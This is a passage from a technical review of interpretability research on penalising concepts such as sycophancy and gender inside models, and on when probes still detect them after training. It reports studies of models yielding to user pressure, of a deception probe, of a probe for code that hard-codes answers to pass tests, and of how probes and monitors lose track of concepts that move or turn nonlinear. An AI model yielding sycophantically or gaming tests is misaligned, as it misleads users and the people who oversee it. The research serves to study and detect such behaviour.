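The test covers a narrow kind of sycophancy, because both the direction and the measure of success come from cases where users object to answers to multiple-choice questions. A model can also flatter users about their work or endorse a bad decision. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found no consistent evidence that these behaviours share a mechanism with factual sycophancy, so the penalty may well not affect them.

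The comparison also omits the most obvious alternative, training the model directly against sycophancy. Pandey's DPO training nearly eliminated agreement with false claims in Mistral 7B. A developer could also change who writes the training answers. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing writers with similar rates of sycophancy. When they trained only on the pairs for which a judge had picked the better answer from a pool of 23 models, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as with the full data. The penalty leaves the data unchanged, but it requires a sycophancy direction, a suitable layer and a search for λ. Without a comparison, it is unclear which approach achieves the same result with fewer drawbacks.

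It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Fel and colleagues measured sycophancy after DPO, but OLMo 3's developers follow DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Blank and colleagues found that this stage leaves the ordinary model's sycophancy roughly unchanged. A penalised model might behave differently, because the penalty would no longer suppress the preference for the old behaviour.

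The bird and X-ray results are also averages over only three runs, and Fel and colleagues followed sycophancy inside the model in detail in only one. All of the authors work at Goodfire, which has an interest in the outcome. In its February 2026 essay *intentional design*, the company describes interpretability as the technology it "was founded to advance and apply".

Independent evidence supports parts of this account. Blank and colleagues, at Stanford and Columbia, discovered the rise in sycophancy, and Fel and colleagues confirmed that filtering does not stop it. Ross and colleagues and Dreyer and colleagues had already shown that similar penalties can make an image classifier ignore a shortcut. Wang and colleagues reduced sycophancy in other models by injecting a feature during training, but that is a form of preventative steering and doesn't test the penalty. No other group seems to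 have replicated the penalty's effect on sycophancy yet, though this may change soon because the result dates from November 2026 and the code is public.

### Resisting pressure and resisting evidence

The sycophancy test has a flaw that matters more than any of these gaps. Blank and colleagues, whose set-up Fel and colleagues followed, use only questions that the model first answered correctly, and count how often it switches to a wrong answer. A model that never changed any answer would therefore get a perfect score. Most benchmarks wouldn't reveal such a model's stubbornness either, because the model answers each question once and its answer isn't challenged.

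Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether four open models keep right answers under pressure and correct wrong ones when given evidence. When a model gave a right answer, they suggested a wrong one and asked if it was sure. When it gave a wrong answer, they supplied a reference note supporting the right one, presented either neutrally or as the user's own claim. They then used DPO to train the models to keep correct answers under pressure, with a few hundred to about a thousand training pairs per model. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

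| Questions | Gives in to pressure | Corrects itself after a neutral note | Corrects itself after the same note from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

The first column shows an improvement in all four cases, but on the fact-checking questions the model lost most of its ability to correct itself after a neutral note, which it had done about 80% of the time before training. On obscure facts it yielded less and corrected itself more. Across the four models and four sets of questions, the training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, and in 9 of those 12 at least one of the two measures of correction got worse, though some of these losses were small. Training on both goals together helped,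 but in 7 of the 16 cases one measure still improved while another got worse.

Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off with a much smaller intervention. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and set them to zero, and did the same in Qwen2.5 7B. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, while scores for reading, factual knowledge and coding stayed close to the original. The models also became less willing to correct a wrong answer when an expert, a textbook or a tool pointed to the right one. The researchers had not used any such examples to choose the weights.

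Large commercial models differ in the same way. Shapira and colleagues suggested answers to four of them, some right and some wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic from the user figures alone, but it followed suggestions less often overall and distinguished less between a user's opinion and a reliable source.

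The two abilities may go together because both involve giving up an answer in response to something in the conversation, and a model may use much of the same machinery for both. Ma and colleagues found that 38 to 90% of the 50 feed-forward neurons with the largest effect on yielding were also among the top 50 for correction, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. The directions in which pressure and evidence move the activations had average cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84. These figures probably overstate the connection, because the researchers compared both kinds of message with no follow-up, so anything the model does in response to a second message counts towards both. Shapira and colleagues ran a cleaner check. They selected weights a second time, using only claims from reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the selection for sycophancy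 with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so the machinery is only partly shared.

Neither team tested a contribution penalty, but there is good reason to expect it to have the same problem. Fel and colleagues' best-documented sycophancy direction contrasts conversations in which OLMo abandoned a correct answer with ones in which it kept it. That contrast captures giving up an answer without good reason, but it may equally capture giving up an answer for any reason. The two can't be separated using this data because no conversation showed a model that was right to change its mind. The same difficulty arises when a background direction is computed from photographs in which most of the water scenes contain waterbirds.

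However, the penalty acts on how strongly the model prefers one training answer over another, and few of the training conversations contain any corrections. It may therefore change the model's response to evidence less than training that rewards the model for standing firm would. This would be easy to settle by giving the penalised OLMo models reference notes on questions they had got wrong.

If the penalty turns out to make models stubborn, a better direction might help. Developers could add justified corrections to the examples without sycophancy, so that the difference of means no longer points towards changing one's mind in general. They could also remove from the sycophancy direction the part it shares with the direction for accepting evidence. Ma and colleagues tried the second idea with steering on TruthfulQA. They counted a setting as selective if it improved both measures of correction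 without increasing yielding. Separating the directions raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36, but two of the four models had only one each.

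## What can a probe on the trained model show, and what can it not?

After training with a contribution penalty, developers can run a probe on the model to see whether its activations still encode the concept. As with any probe, success does not show that the model's output depends on the concept. If the probe fails, the concept may be gone or may be encoded in a form that this probe can't detect.

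### Five reading tests

Fel and colleagues order the possible tests by how much of the original probe may change. The table applies them to a résumé screener trained with a penalty on gender. The AUROC values are invented, and the original probe scored 0.98 before training.

| Test on the trained screener | What may differ from the original probe | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the original probe | Nothing | 0.52 |
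| Refit a linear probe | Direction | 0.60 |
| Refit a nonlinear probe | Direction and type of probe | 0.97 |
| Read another layer (here, a linear probe two layers later) | Direction, type and layer | 0.95 |
| Use another model | Everything | 0.99 |

Reusing the original probe shows whether an existing monitor still works. Here it doesn't, since 0.52 is close to guessing, but gender may have moved or disappeared. A small movement would not have broken the probe. If its scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then

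AUROC = Φ(*d*′ / √2)

where *d*′ is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a *d*′ of about 2.9. If training rotates the gender direction by 50 degrees and changes nothing else, the distance along the old direction shrinks by a factor of cos 50° = 0.64, and the original probe still scores 0.91. After a rotation of 80 degrees it scores 0.64. Beyond 90 degrees the ranking reverses and the AUROC drops below 0.5, as in one run by Fel and colleagues where it reached 0.30. Such a probe still carries information, because flipping its sign would give 0.70.

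A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a working monitor either. If training lowers every score by three points, the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same, but a monitor that flags scores above zero may no longer flag anything. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied a probe for harmful prompts, unchanged, to models after a fine-tuning attack on their safety training. The probe's AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942, but with the old threshold its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on harmful and benign prompts) was only 60.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts raised this to 71.3%.

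Refitting a linear probe at the same layer shows whether the concept has moved to another direction. If the refitted probe had scored 0.97 on the screener, the developers would have known that gender had moved and could have used the new probe as their monitor. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example of why the original probe's failure proves so little. Suppose the activations store a label *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), which makes the probe useless, but a refitted probe reads the second copy without loss. Jiang saw the same in small networks trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. One probe had an accuracy of 0.987 before the projection, and the refitted probe had 0.988 afterwards.

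The refitted linear probe on the screener scored only 0.60, so hardly any gender information remains in linear form. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can find it in other forms. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is *c*, which is +1 for experienced applicants and −1 for the rest, and another is *c* × *g*, where *g* is +1 for women and −1 for men. If half the women and half the men are experienced, every linear probe scores 0.5, because both coordinates average zero for each gender. A probe that can multiply the two coordinates recovers gender exactly, because *c*² × *g* = *g*. The invented 0.97 would mean that the screener's activations still contained gender in a form that linear probes can't read.

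Probing a later layer can show whether the model recovers the concept. If a linear probe two layers later scored 0.95, that would show that the layers in between had turned gender back into a form that a simple readout can use. Fel and colleagues found almost this pattern when they applied LEACE, a method that makes the average activations of two groups equal, at block 9 of their bird classifier. The original probe detected the background with an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers. Probing an earlier layer is less informative, because a model may well represent gender there and discard it later.

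Another model can read the résumé or the screener's written output. Its score doesn't measure what the screener represents, but it helps check the test set. If a capable language model could not tell the applicants' gender from the résumés either, we would not be surprised if every other probe failed. Another model is also the natural choice for monitoring behaviour, such as whether an answer flatters the user.

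These tests can show that a concept has been re-encoded and can support a claim of erasure, but they can't distinguish a concept that is encoded but unused from one that is overridden. The original probe may still score 0.98 in both cases because gender is still encoded in the same place. The two cases differ in what later layers do with it.

### What the probe reads and what the model uses

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features behind a probe's score with those behind the model's answer. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and took a linear probe that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They used an SAE to split the activations at the probe's layer into 16,384 features. They ranked these by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly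 small changes in them affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though this is more than the 2.4 expected by chance.

They then ablated sets of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed about 1%. The probe's score, however, shifted more when they removed the probe-only features (24%) than when they removed the shared ones (5%). The gap in behaviour was narrower when they ranked the features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other, with 12.2% of answers changing for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

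Projecting out the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something relevant, but its weights poorly predicted which parts of that direction mattered. In a sample of 800 statements, ablating the 16 shared features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changes did not restore honesty. The features seem to supply evidence for answering "True", whatever the right answer is. These results come from one model, one layer and one task.

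Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method on a probe for Qwen3 8B that detects code that hard-codes answers to pass the visible tests. The SAE was the problem here because its reconstruction missed most of the probe's signal. An SAE reproduces activations only up to an error *ε*, so a linear probe's score splits into a part from the reconstruction and a part from the error. The probe's margin, which measures how clearly it separates hard-coded solutions from other code, was 3.84 on the real activations. The reconstruction accounted for 1.00 of this and the error for 2.84, or 74%.

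Ablating the 50 features that seemed to matter most to this probe changed 32.7% of its predictions on the reconstructed activations, but only 2.1% on the real ones. Tiwari and colleagues call this a boundary case, and the result concerns the probe's predictions, not the model's behaviour. Still, developers who used this probe to pick SAE features to penalise would have missed most of the signal it reads, so they should compute the split before trusting the features.

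A probe can also be right when the model's answer is wrong, even if the information the probe uses reaches the model's output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a model must choose between two classes. Its logit for the first class is always 0, and its logit for the second is −1 when the second class is correct and −2 otherwise. The model always chooses the first class, so it is wrong whenever the second is correct. A probe on the activations could get all of these cases right, but so could a probe on the logits, because the second logit is higher when the second class is correct, though never high enough to change the model's choice.

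Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether probes on the final activations of a late checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, outperformed probes on its logits on questions the model had got wrong. They found no advantage, but they had only 20 training examples per class. This is a reason to examine a screener's scores as well as its accept-or-reject decisions, since gender may shift a score without changing any decision in the test set.

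Probe accuracy also doesn't reliably show where in the model to intervene. Jiang fine-tuned a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, a type of model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, to track how deeply brackets were nested. A probe was most accurate at layer 23 (99.0%), but projecting out its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.67 points. Doing the same at layer 19 lowered it by 46.3 points on average, though this varied a lot between training runs. Developers who penalise a concept at the layer where a probe detects it most accurately may therefore choose the wrong layer.

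### When every probe fails

Nonlinear probes differ in which patterns they can detect, so a concept hidden from one may be easy for another to detect. The method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) removed gender well enough to defeat the type of nonlinear classifier it was designed against, but classifiers of other types still recovered it. In one test in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026), small neural networks did no better than guessing, while a support vector machine, another standard classifier, was right about 80% of the time. Akbari and colleagues therefore try several nonlinear probes and report the highest accuracy.

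When a probe fails to find a feature, the strength of that evidence depends on what comes after the probed layer. In Fel and colleagues' bird classifier, only a small readout followed the last layer. A probe more powerful than that readout should be able to find anything the readout could use, so if it can't find the background, that is good evidence that the background no longer affects the label. At an earlier layer, all the remaining layers can act as decoders, so a probe's failure there is weaker evidence.

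A refitted linear probe can fail while the model still works. In one of Jiang's training runs, a small Mamba model tracked whether the number of ones was odd. Jiang fitted a probe, projected out its direction, and repeated this until 23 directions were gone. A new linear probe was then right 51.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, but the model solved the task as well as before. The same procedure on other models and runs usually destroyed most of their performance.

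### Controls

A probe must be tested on examples that were not used to fit it. If a model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always separate 1,000 examples perfectly, even with random labels. The test examples should also differ from the fitting examples in relevant ways, such as the questions they contain. Fel and colleagues tested for sycophancy on questions they had not used to compute the sycophancy direction, and used separate questions to fit, calibrate and test the probe. They ran the same prepared conversations through the model at different stages of training. The model's own conversations would have been less suitable, because a model that has stopped being sycophantic produces few sycophantic examples.

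In their test, though, each pair of conversations differed only in the last reply, which was one of five sentences that gave in or five that stood firm. The same sentences appeared in the fitting and test sets, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising an apology. A high AUROC on this test therefore doesn't prove that the probe can detect sycophancy in ordinary writing. A classifier that uses only the words is a useful baseline. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, such a baseline had an AUROC of 0.813, only slightly below the activation probe's weakest result of 0.824.

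Comparing the probe with a random direction can expose a similar problem. Fel and colleagues looked for the tokens where their sycophancy directions were most active in training answers that a judge model had labelled sycophantic. The patterns looked much like those of a random direction. A language model that described the tokens without knowing which direction they came from mostly mentioned formatting and sequence boundaries. Jiang compared how much activations vary along the probe's direction and along random directions. In most cases they varied tens of times more along the probe's direction. In a pretrained Mamba model, the variation was about equal, so projecting out the probe's direction removed almost nothing and the ablation result meant little.

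The probe's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can learn, also needs a limit. Akbari and colleagues point out that without any constraint, one can find functions that appear to link two unrelated variables in a finite sample. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so that a probe could predict the labels only by memorising them. They then defined

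selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 92% on the random one has a selectivity of 5 points, and much of its accuracy may come from memorisation. A probe with accuracies of 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points and is more convincing, despite its lower accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech.

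*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports using controls but criticises this design. Real words can belong to more than one category, as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the random task gives each word a single label. The best possible probe for the random task memorises the labels and guesses the most common one for new words, so the task may be very unlike the real one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the way to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from the representation. In penalised models, a probe weak enough to be highly selective may also be too weak to find a nonlinear code, so it is better to report several probes of increasing capacity, each with its own control.

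The last control is a copy of the model fine-tuned in the same way without the penalty. Ordinary training degrades old probes by widely varying amounts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound alarming. When a base model's probe was applied unchanged to its distilled and instruction-tuned successors, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 in any of eight cases. Ravulapalli and Chadha saw a much larger change in a version of OLMo 3 7B trained by reinforcement learning to write code, with no penalty. Their probe identified which task the prompt had assigned to which name. The original probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a refitted probe reached 0.792. Roughly half of the drop was therefore due to an outdated probe, and the rest was a loss of linear readability.

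The result can also depend on which token the probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how well models represent the authorship of a text. Probes carried over almost perfectly between the base and post-trained models when they read the tokens of the text. At the last token, where the model forms its answer, they carried over only partly, although probes fitted separately to each model could still read authorship there.

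Suppose a copy of the résumé screener trained without the penalty scores 0.90 with the original probe, compared with 0.98 before training and 0.52 for the penalised screener. Ordinary fine-tuning would account for 0.08 of the drop and the penalty for the other 0.38. The same comparison applies to nonlinear probes. In Fel and colleagues' experiments on harmful answers, a nonlinear probe beat a linear one by 0.02 to 0.04, but its advantage was similar in a model trained without any penalty on harmfulness, so the gain wasn't evidence that training had hidden the concept in a nonlinear form.

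## Where does the concept go when its contribution is penalised?

After training with a penalty, the concept can stay where it was but go unused, move to a new direction, vanish from the penalised layer, or survive there in a form that only a nonlinear probe can detect. Fel and colleagues saw all four outcomes in their bird classifier. In a language model, they saw the concept move only partly. The table gives one measured case of each outcome, with the AUROC of the original probe and the result of fitting a new one.

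| What happened to the concept | Case | Original probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed and went unused | Bird backgrounds, gradient penalty at the last layer | Near 1.0 | Not needed |
| Moved partly to a new direction | Sycophancy, gradient × input at block 17 | 0.931, down from 0.981 | Linear: perfect |
| Vanished from the layer | Bird backgrounds, gradient × input at the last layer | Near 0.5 | Nonlinear: also failed |
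| Took a nonlinear form | Bird backgrounds, linear erasure at block 9 | 0.44 | Linear: 0.59; nonlinear: above 0.98 |

### The background in the bird photographs

The gradient, SmoothGrad and noise penalties act mainly on the readout. After training with them, the background was still readable in its old direction, even though the whole network was trainable and the readout had largely stopped relying on it.

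The direction representing the background changed when the researchers kept penalising the original one. They recomputed the difference of means throughout training and found that its direction hardly changed without a penalty. With the fixed penalty, it rotated away from the penalised direction while worst-group accuracy rose. The readout had stopped using the old direction, and the encoder had begun to represent the background along a new one that the penalty did not cover. A developer who watched only the accuracy and the penalty would have missed this, because both looked good. Recomputing the direction reveals the drift, as does measuring the contribution along the new direction. Each time the penalised direction was refreshed, that contribution dropped sharply, as did the distance between land and water activations.

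Fel and colleagues averaged the activations for each combination of bird and background to see how the concept vanished. Under the plain gradient penalty, the four averages moved but stayed apart. Under gradient × input with a refreshed direction, the land and water averages merged within each type of bird. Training had shrunk the concept's coordinate, one of the two factors in this penalty. But the formula alone doesn't determine the outcome, since at block 9 the original probe still scored at least 0.98 under every contribution penalty, including gradient × input.

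The nonlinear form appeared when the researchers used LEACE instead of a contribution penalty. LEACE equalises the averages of the land and water activations, but the two groups can still differ in their covariance, the pattern in which activations spread around that average. They can be like two long, thin clouds of points with the same centre but tilted in different directions, which only a curved boundary can separate. In just the two directions of greatest variance, such a boundary separated land from water with an AUROC of 0.842, and a probe on the full activations did much better. Plain projection, and a method that repeats it many times, left the same kind of nonlinear trace at block 9.

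### One sycophancy run

Fel and colleagues followed the concept closely in only one language-model run, which trained OLMo 3 7B for 975 steps with gradient × input. The original sycophancy direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931. A newly fitted linear probe stayed perfect throughout, although the test's stock replies make a perfect score fairly easy.

The researchers also split each new sycophancy direction into a part parallel to the original and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part grew early in training and then levelled off. It was always shorter than the parallel part, so the direction turned by less than 45 degrees. The fall in AUROC from 0.981 to 0.931 fits this, since it corresponds to a rotation of about 44 degrees if the scores are normally distributed.

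A concept could also become hard to detect by merging with something the model needs. To check this, the researchers compared the sycophancy direction with the average difference between preferred and rejected answers, which is roughly what DPO teaches. The cosine similarity stayed below 0.1 for the original direction and below 0.05 for the perpendicular part. Most of the concept therefore stayed in place, and the part that moved was still easy to find.

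### Why a fixed projection does not hold

Fel and colleagues explain the drift with a two-layer linear network. They analyse a projection because the network can then keep using the concept only by encoding it somewhere else. With a linear readout, a very strong contribution penalty has much the same effect.

Suppose a résumé screener reads experience *e* and gender *g*, which are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Its encoder *W* stores them in separate coordinates, *z* = (*e*, *g*), and its readout *w* = (2, 0.5) gives the score 2*e* + 0.5*g*. This is the best possible fit to past hiring decisions, so training has stopped. Developers now add a projection *P* that sets the second coordinate to 0 before the readout, and they continue training. Let *δ* be the error, meaning the score minus the target. For squared error, training changes the weights at the rates

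d*w*/d*t* = −*PW* mean(*δx*)

d*W*/d*t* = −(*Pw*) mean(*δx*)ᵀ

where *x* = (*e*, *g*). Both right-hand sides contain *P*, so neither has a component along the deleted direction. The encoder's old way of writing gender gets no gradient, and neither does the readout's old weight of 0.5. Both stay exactly as they were.

The part of the encoder that handles gender is the second column of *W*, which changes at the rate

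d*W*₉/d*t* = −(*Pw*) mean(*δg*)

Here *W*₉ stands for the gender column. Before the projection, the error had no correlation with gender, because the screener was already using gender as well as it could. The projection removes the gender term from every score, so *δ* = −0.5*g* and mean(*δg*) = −0.5. The surviving part of the readout is *Pw* = (2, 0). The gender column therefore grows at a rate of (1, 0), so gender starts to appear in the first coordinate, alongside experience. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step adds 0.01*g* there. The readout doubles this to 0.02*g*, which is 4% of what the projection removed. If the other weights stayed fixed, the growth would stop at 0.25*g*, with gender back at its full influence on the score.

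The speed of the rebuild depends on how much losing the concept hurts task performance and on how strongly the readout uses what remains after the projection. It doesn't depend on how much of the new encoding already exists, so the rebuild doesn't start slowly. The new encoding uses the same direction that the readout uses for experience, because the gradient enters along that direction. A second projection along the new gender direction would therefore delete experience too. Since the old route is intact, removing the first projection after training would make gender count twice in this example, contributing 0.5 through each route.

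Stopping training early can help when a legitimate feature correlates with the concept, because the network can recover part of its lost accuracy by relying on that feature, and it does so faster than it rebuilds the concept. At a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the best moment recovers all but about 2% of the loss caused by the projection, while reliance on the concept returns to 53% of its old level. Without any correlation, reliance would be back at 86% by the time the network had recovered as much. At a correlation of 0.5, the benefit almost disappears. Fel and colleagues see this as a reason to use such interventions in short fine-tuning runs and not in pretraining. But a résumé detail that correlates with gender at 0.95 is a stand-in for gender, so a screener that relied on it would hardly be fairer.

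Deeper networks with a residual stream can bypass the projection in more ways. The gradient trains every block before the projection to rebuild the concept, and only the last of those blocks has output weights that stay frozen along the deleted direction.

This suggests that training against a concept should mostly change the blocks below the intervention, and the sycophancy experiment supports this. Fel and colleagues copied blocks from a penalised OLMo model into the model trained with ordinary DPO. Copying five consecutive blocks ending at or just above the penalised layer transferred up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy. Copying a single block transferred at most 20%, and none if the block was above the penalised layer.

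### How often to refresh

If a fixed projection fails because the concept moves, the obvious remedy is to recompute the direction regularly. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small network with one ReLU block on each side of the projection. The network predicted a yes-or-no label from several legitimate features and one unwanted feature. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it. They measured how well probes could read the unwanted feature by *R*², the share of its variance that a probe explains. They also deleted the feature's current direction once more and measured accuracy immediately afterwards, which should fall if the network still relied on a linear encoding.

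| Measure | Refresh every 20 steps or more | Refresh every 10 steps or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, *R*² | 0.90 to 0.93 | At most 0.014 |
| Accuracy just after a fresh deletion | About 0.50 | 0.80 |

With slow refreshes, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the unwanted feature each time, which a probe could find and a new projection could remove. Accuracy then fell to chance, below what was possible without the unwanted feature, because each rebuilt direction overlapped with the legitimate ones. With fast refreshes, the linear probe found almost nothing, yet the network performed almost as well as it did without the intervention. The part of the activations that depended nonlinearly on the unwanted feature had grown from 0.04 to about 0.29 of their overall size, and a nonlinear probe recovered the feature with an *R*² of 0.99.

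The boundary between 10 and 20 steps is not fixed. Those results come from one training run per setting, and in a second set of five runs, refreshing every 20 steps produced the nonlinear code instead of the linear one. For the first 500 steps the network kept rebuilding a linear encoding, so a developer who stopped there would have seen only that. Then it switched, and by step 800 every run was within 0.01 of the best possible accuracy right after a fresh deletion. These step counts also don't carry over to language models. In the sycophancy run, the researchers refreshed every 10 steps, and sycophancy remained linearly readable. That run used a finite penalty, which leaves the concept in place, and a far smaller learning rate.

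The choice of direction matters here too. When the researchers projected out the direction of a least-squares probe in this network, a new linear probe could still read the unwanted feature perfectly and accuracy did not change, so the network did not need to encode the feature elsewhere.

### How a product hides the concept

The code that the network learned is approximately the unwanted feature multiplied by a legitimate one. A single ReLU unit is enough to produce such a product. Take the résumé screener again, with *c* = ±1 for experience and *g* = ±1 for gender. A unit that adds the two gives

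ReLU(*c* + *g*) = (1 + *c* + *g* + *cg*) / 2

which is 2 for experienced women and 0 for everyone else. A linear erasure of gender removes the *g* term. It leaves the product *cg*, whose average is the same for women and men if experience is equally common among them.

A linear readout can't use the product *cg* to reduce the error left by the erasure. That error is proportional to −*g* for each applicant, so a useful signal has to correlate with *g*. The product's correlation with *g* is the average of *cg* × *g* = *c*, which is zero when half the applicants are experienced. The average gradient on the product's weight is therefore zero, so training doesn't increase that weight.

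A later ReLU unit can recover gender from the product *cg* because it also receives *c*. Given the input *c* + *cg*, it outputs (1 + *c* + *cg* + *g*) / 2, which contains gender as a linear term. Fel and colleagues confirmed this by removing the block above the projection, so that a linear readout followed directly. A nonlinear probe could still find the unwanted feature in the activations, but the network could not use it. Frequent refreshes then drove the network's accuracy to 0.50, because each one also removed some of the legitimate features.

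The products are present before training. In an untrained network, a nonlinear probe could already recover the unwanted feature after linear erasure, with an *R*² of 0.94 to 0.95. Training adds a stronger signal and a block above that can decode it. Neither is much use without the other, which explains why the nonlinear code takes longer to develop than a linear rebuild.

It is unclear how far this applies to real models. The bird classifier shows the expected symptoms after LEACE, but that does not prove it uses this particular product. A probe that looks for products of two features might also miss more complicated codes, which could combine several legitimate features or spread over many tokens. The contribution penalties did not produce a nonlinear code in the bird classifier, so the result is mainly a warning about methods that delete a direction repeatedly.

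### A feature below the threshold

The concept can also stay in the activations while the readout no longer outputs it. *Hidden not Deleted* examines this in networks small enough that the researchers could trace every feature's contribution. Each network compresses 16 inputs into four numbers and then reconstructs them, and each input is present about one time in ten. Sixteen features can't all have orthogonal directions in four dimensions, so some must overlap. The researchers gave two of them, A and B, exactly opposite directions, which is the extreme case. They trained the network to reconstruct its inputs, then froze the encoder and penalised the square of B's output.

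Deleting B's direction is a poor option here because it also deletes A's. LEACE lowered the AUROC for detecting B to 0.502 but more than doubled the error on A. Training the readout with the penalty lowered the AUROC to 0.504 without affecting A.

B's output is a ReLU applied to a score plus a constant, the bias. After suppression, this sum was negative on nearly every input, so the output was almost always zero. Yet in all 100 networks of this kind, the presence of B still raised the score. Restoring the old bias raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the cases with B, so the recovery was only partial.

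Another attempted recovery was to replace the ReLU with the absolute value of the score. This made B's output large again, but the AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing. A points the opposite way from B and pushes the score further below zero, so the absolute value is highest when A is present alone. Testing only inputs that contain B would have wrongly suggested that the feature had come back.

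Restoring the bias worked much less well in a design with an extra trainable layer in between, raising the AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538. With GELU units, a smoother alternative to ReLU, there was nothing to restore, because B's output still ranked inputs as well as before (AUROC 0.851) even though the penalty had shrunk it by about 95%. Amplifying that output downstream would have given a working detector.

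When the encoder was also trained, at the same rate as the readout, B faded from the activations. The length of its direction shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe, built from many small decision trees, still reached 0.722, so some information about B remained, but adding noise at 10% of the activations' original size reduced that probe's AUROC to 0.502.

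Most of this fading did not come from the penalty. When the researchers trained the encoder on the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B's output, the length of B's direction still fell to 0.0025. When they also removed B from the inputs, the length stayed at exactly 0.2. Training on B's output alone, with the penalty, reduced it only to 0.176. B was statistically independent of the other features, so in the shared space it only added noise, and shrinking its direction improved their reconstruction.

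This suggests a second way that contribution penalties could erase a concept. Once a readout no longer uses the concept, ordinary task training may gradually remove it if it interferes with useful features. A stop-gradient on the concept's coordinate would not prevent that. No one has tested this in a language model, where features are rarely independent and fine-tuning runs are short.

### Circuits that move without a penalty

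In the experiments so far, the concept moved or faded because training put pressure on it or on its neighbours. A circuit can also change during ordinary fine-tuning, which complicates any method that chooses its target in advance. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the circuits for five tasks while they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. At each stage they estimated how much every connection in the circuit affected the output, then summed the changes to measure movement. The circuits shifted substantially, even for choosing gendered pronouns, which Mistral already did with more than 85% accuracy. Connections through attention changed much more than those through feed-forward blocks.

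They then tested a popular method that finds the components responsible for a task and fine-tunes only those. Training only the 800 components of the original circuit worked better than training the whole model. But training 800 randomly chosen components worked about as well, so the benefit came from changing less of the model, not from locating the task. The original circuit did slightly better at forgetting biological facts, a task that depends more on feed-forward blocks, scoring 0.736 against 0.716 for random components. For forgetting a copying skill that relies on attention, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952. Choosing components from the circuit found after a trial fine-tuning run gave clearly better results on arithmetic, but it requires training the model twice.

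The distance measure probably overstates the movement, because it also rises when the same components do the same job more strongly. Chhabra and colleagues saw this strengthening when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on correct sentences, and Pandey found that Llama's shared heads for detecting false claims largely survived retraining. Still, a refresh recomputes the direction at one chosen layer, so it can't follow a computation that moves to another layer.

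Some evidence suggests that the penalty acts locally. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) penalised a probe's score at layer 22 and found that the representation drifted at layers 18 and 22, but not at layers 9 or 35.

### Suppressing grammar during pretraining

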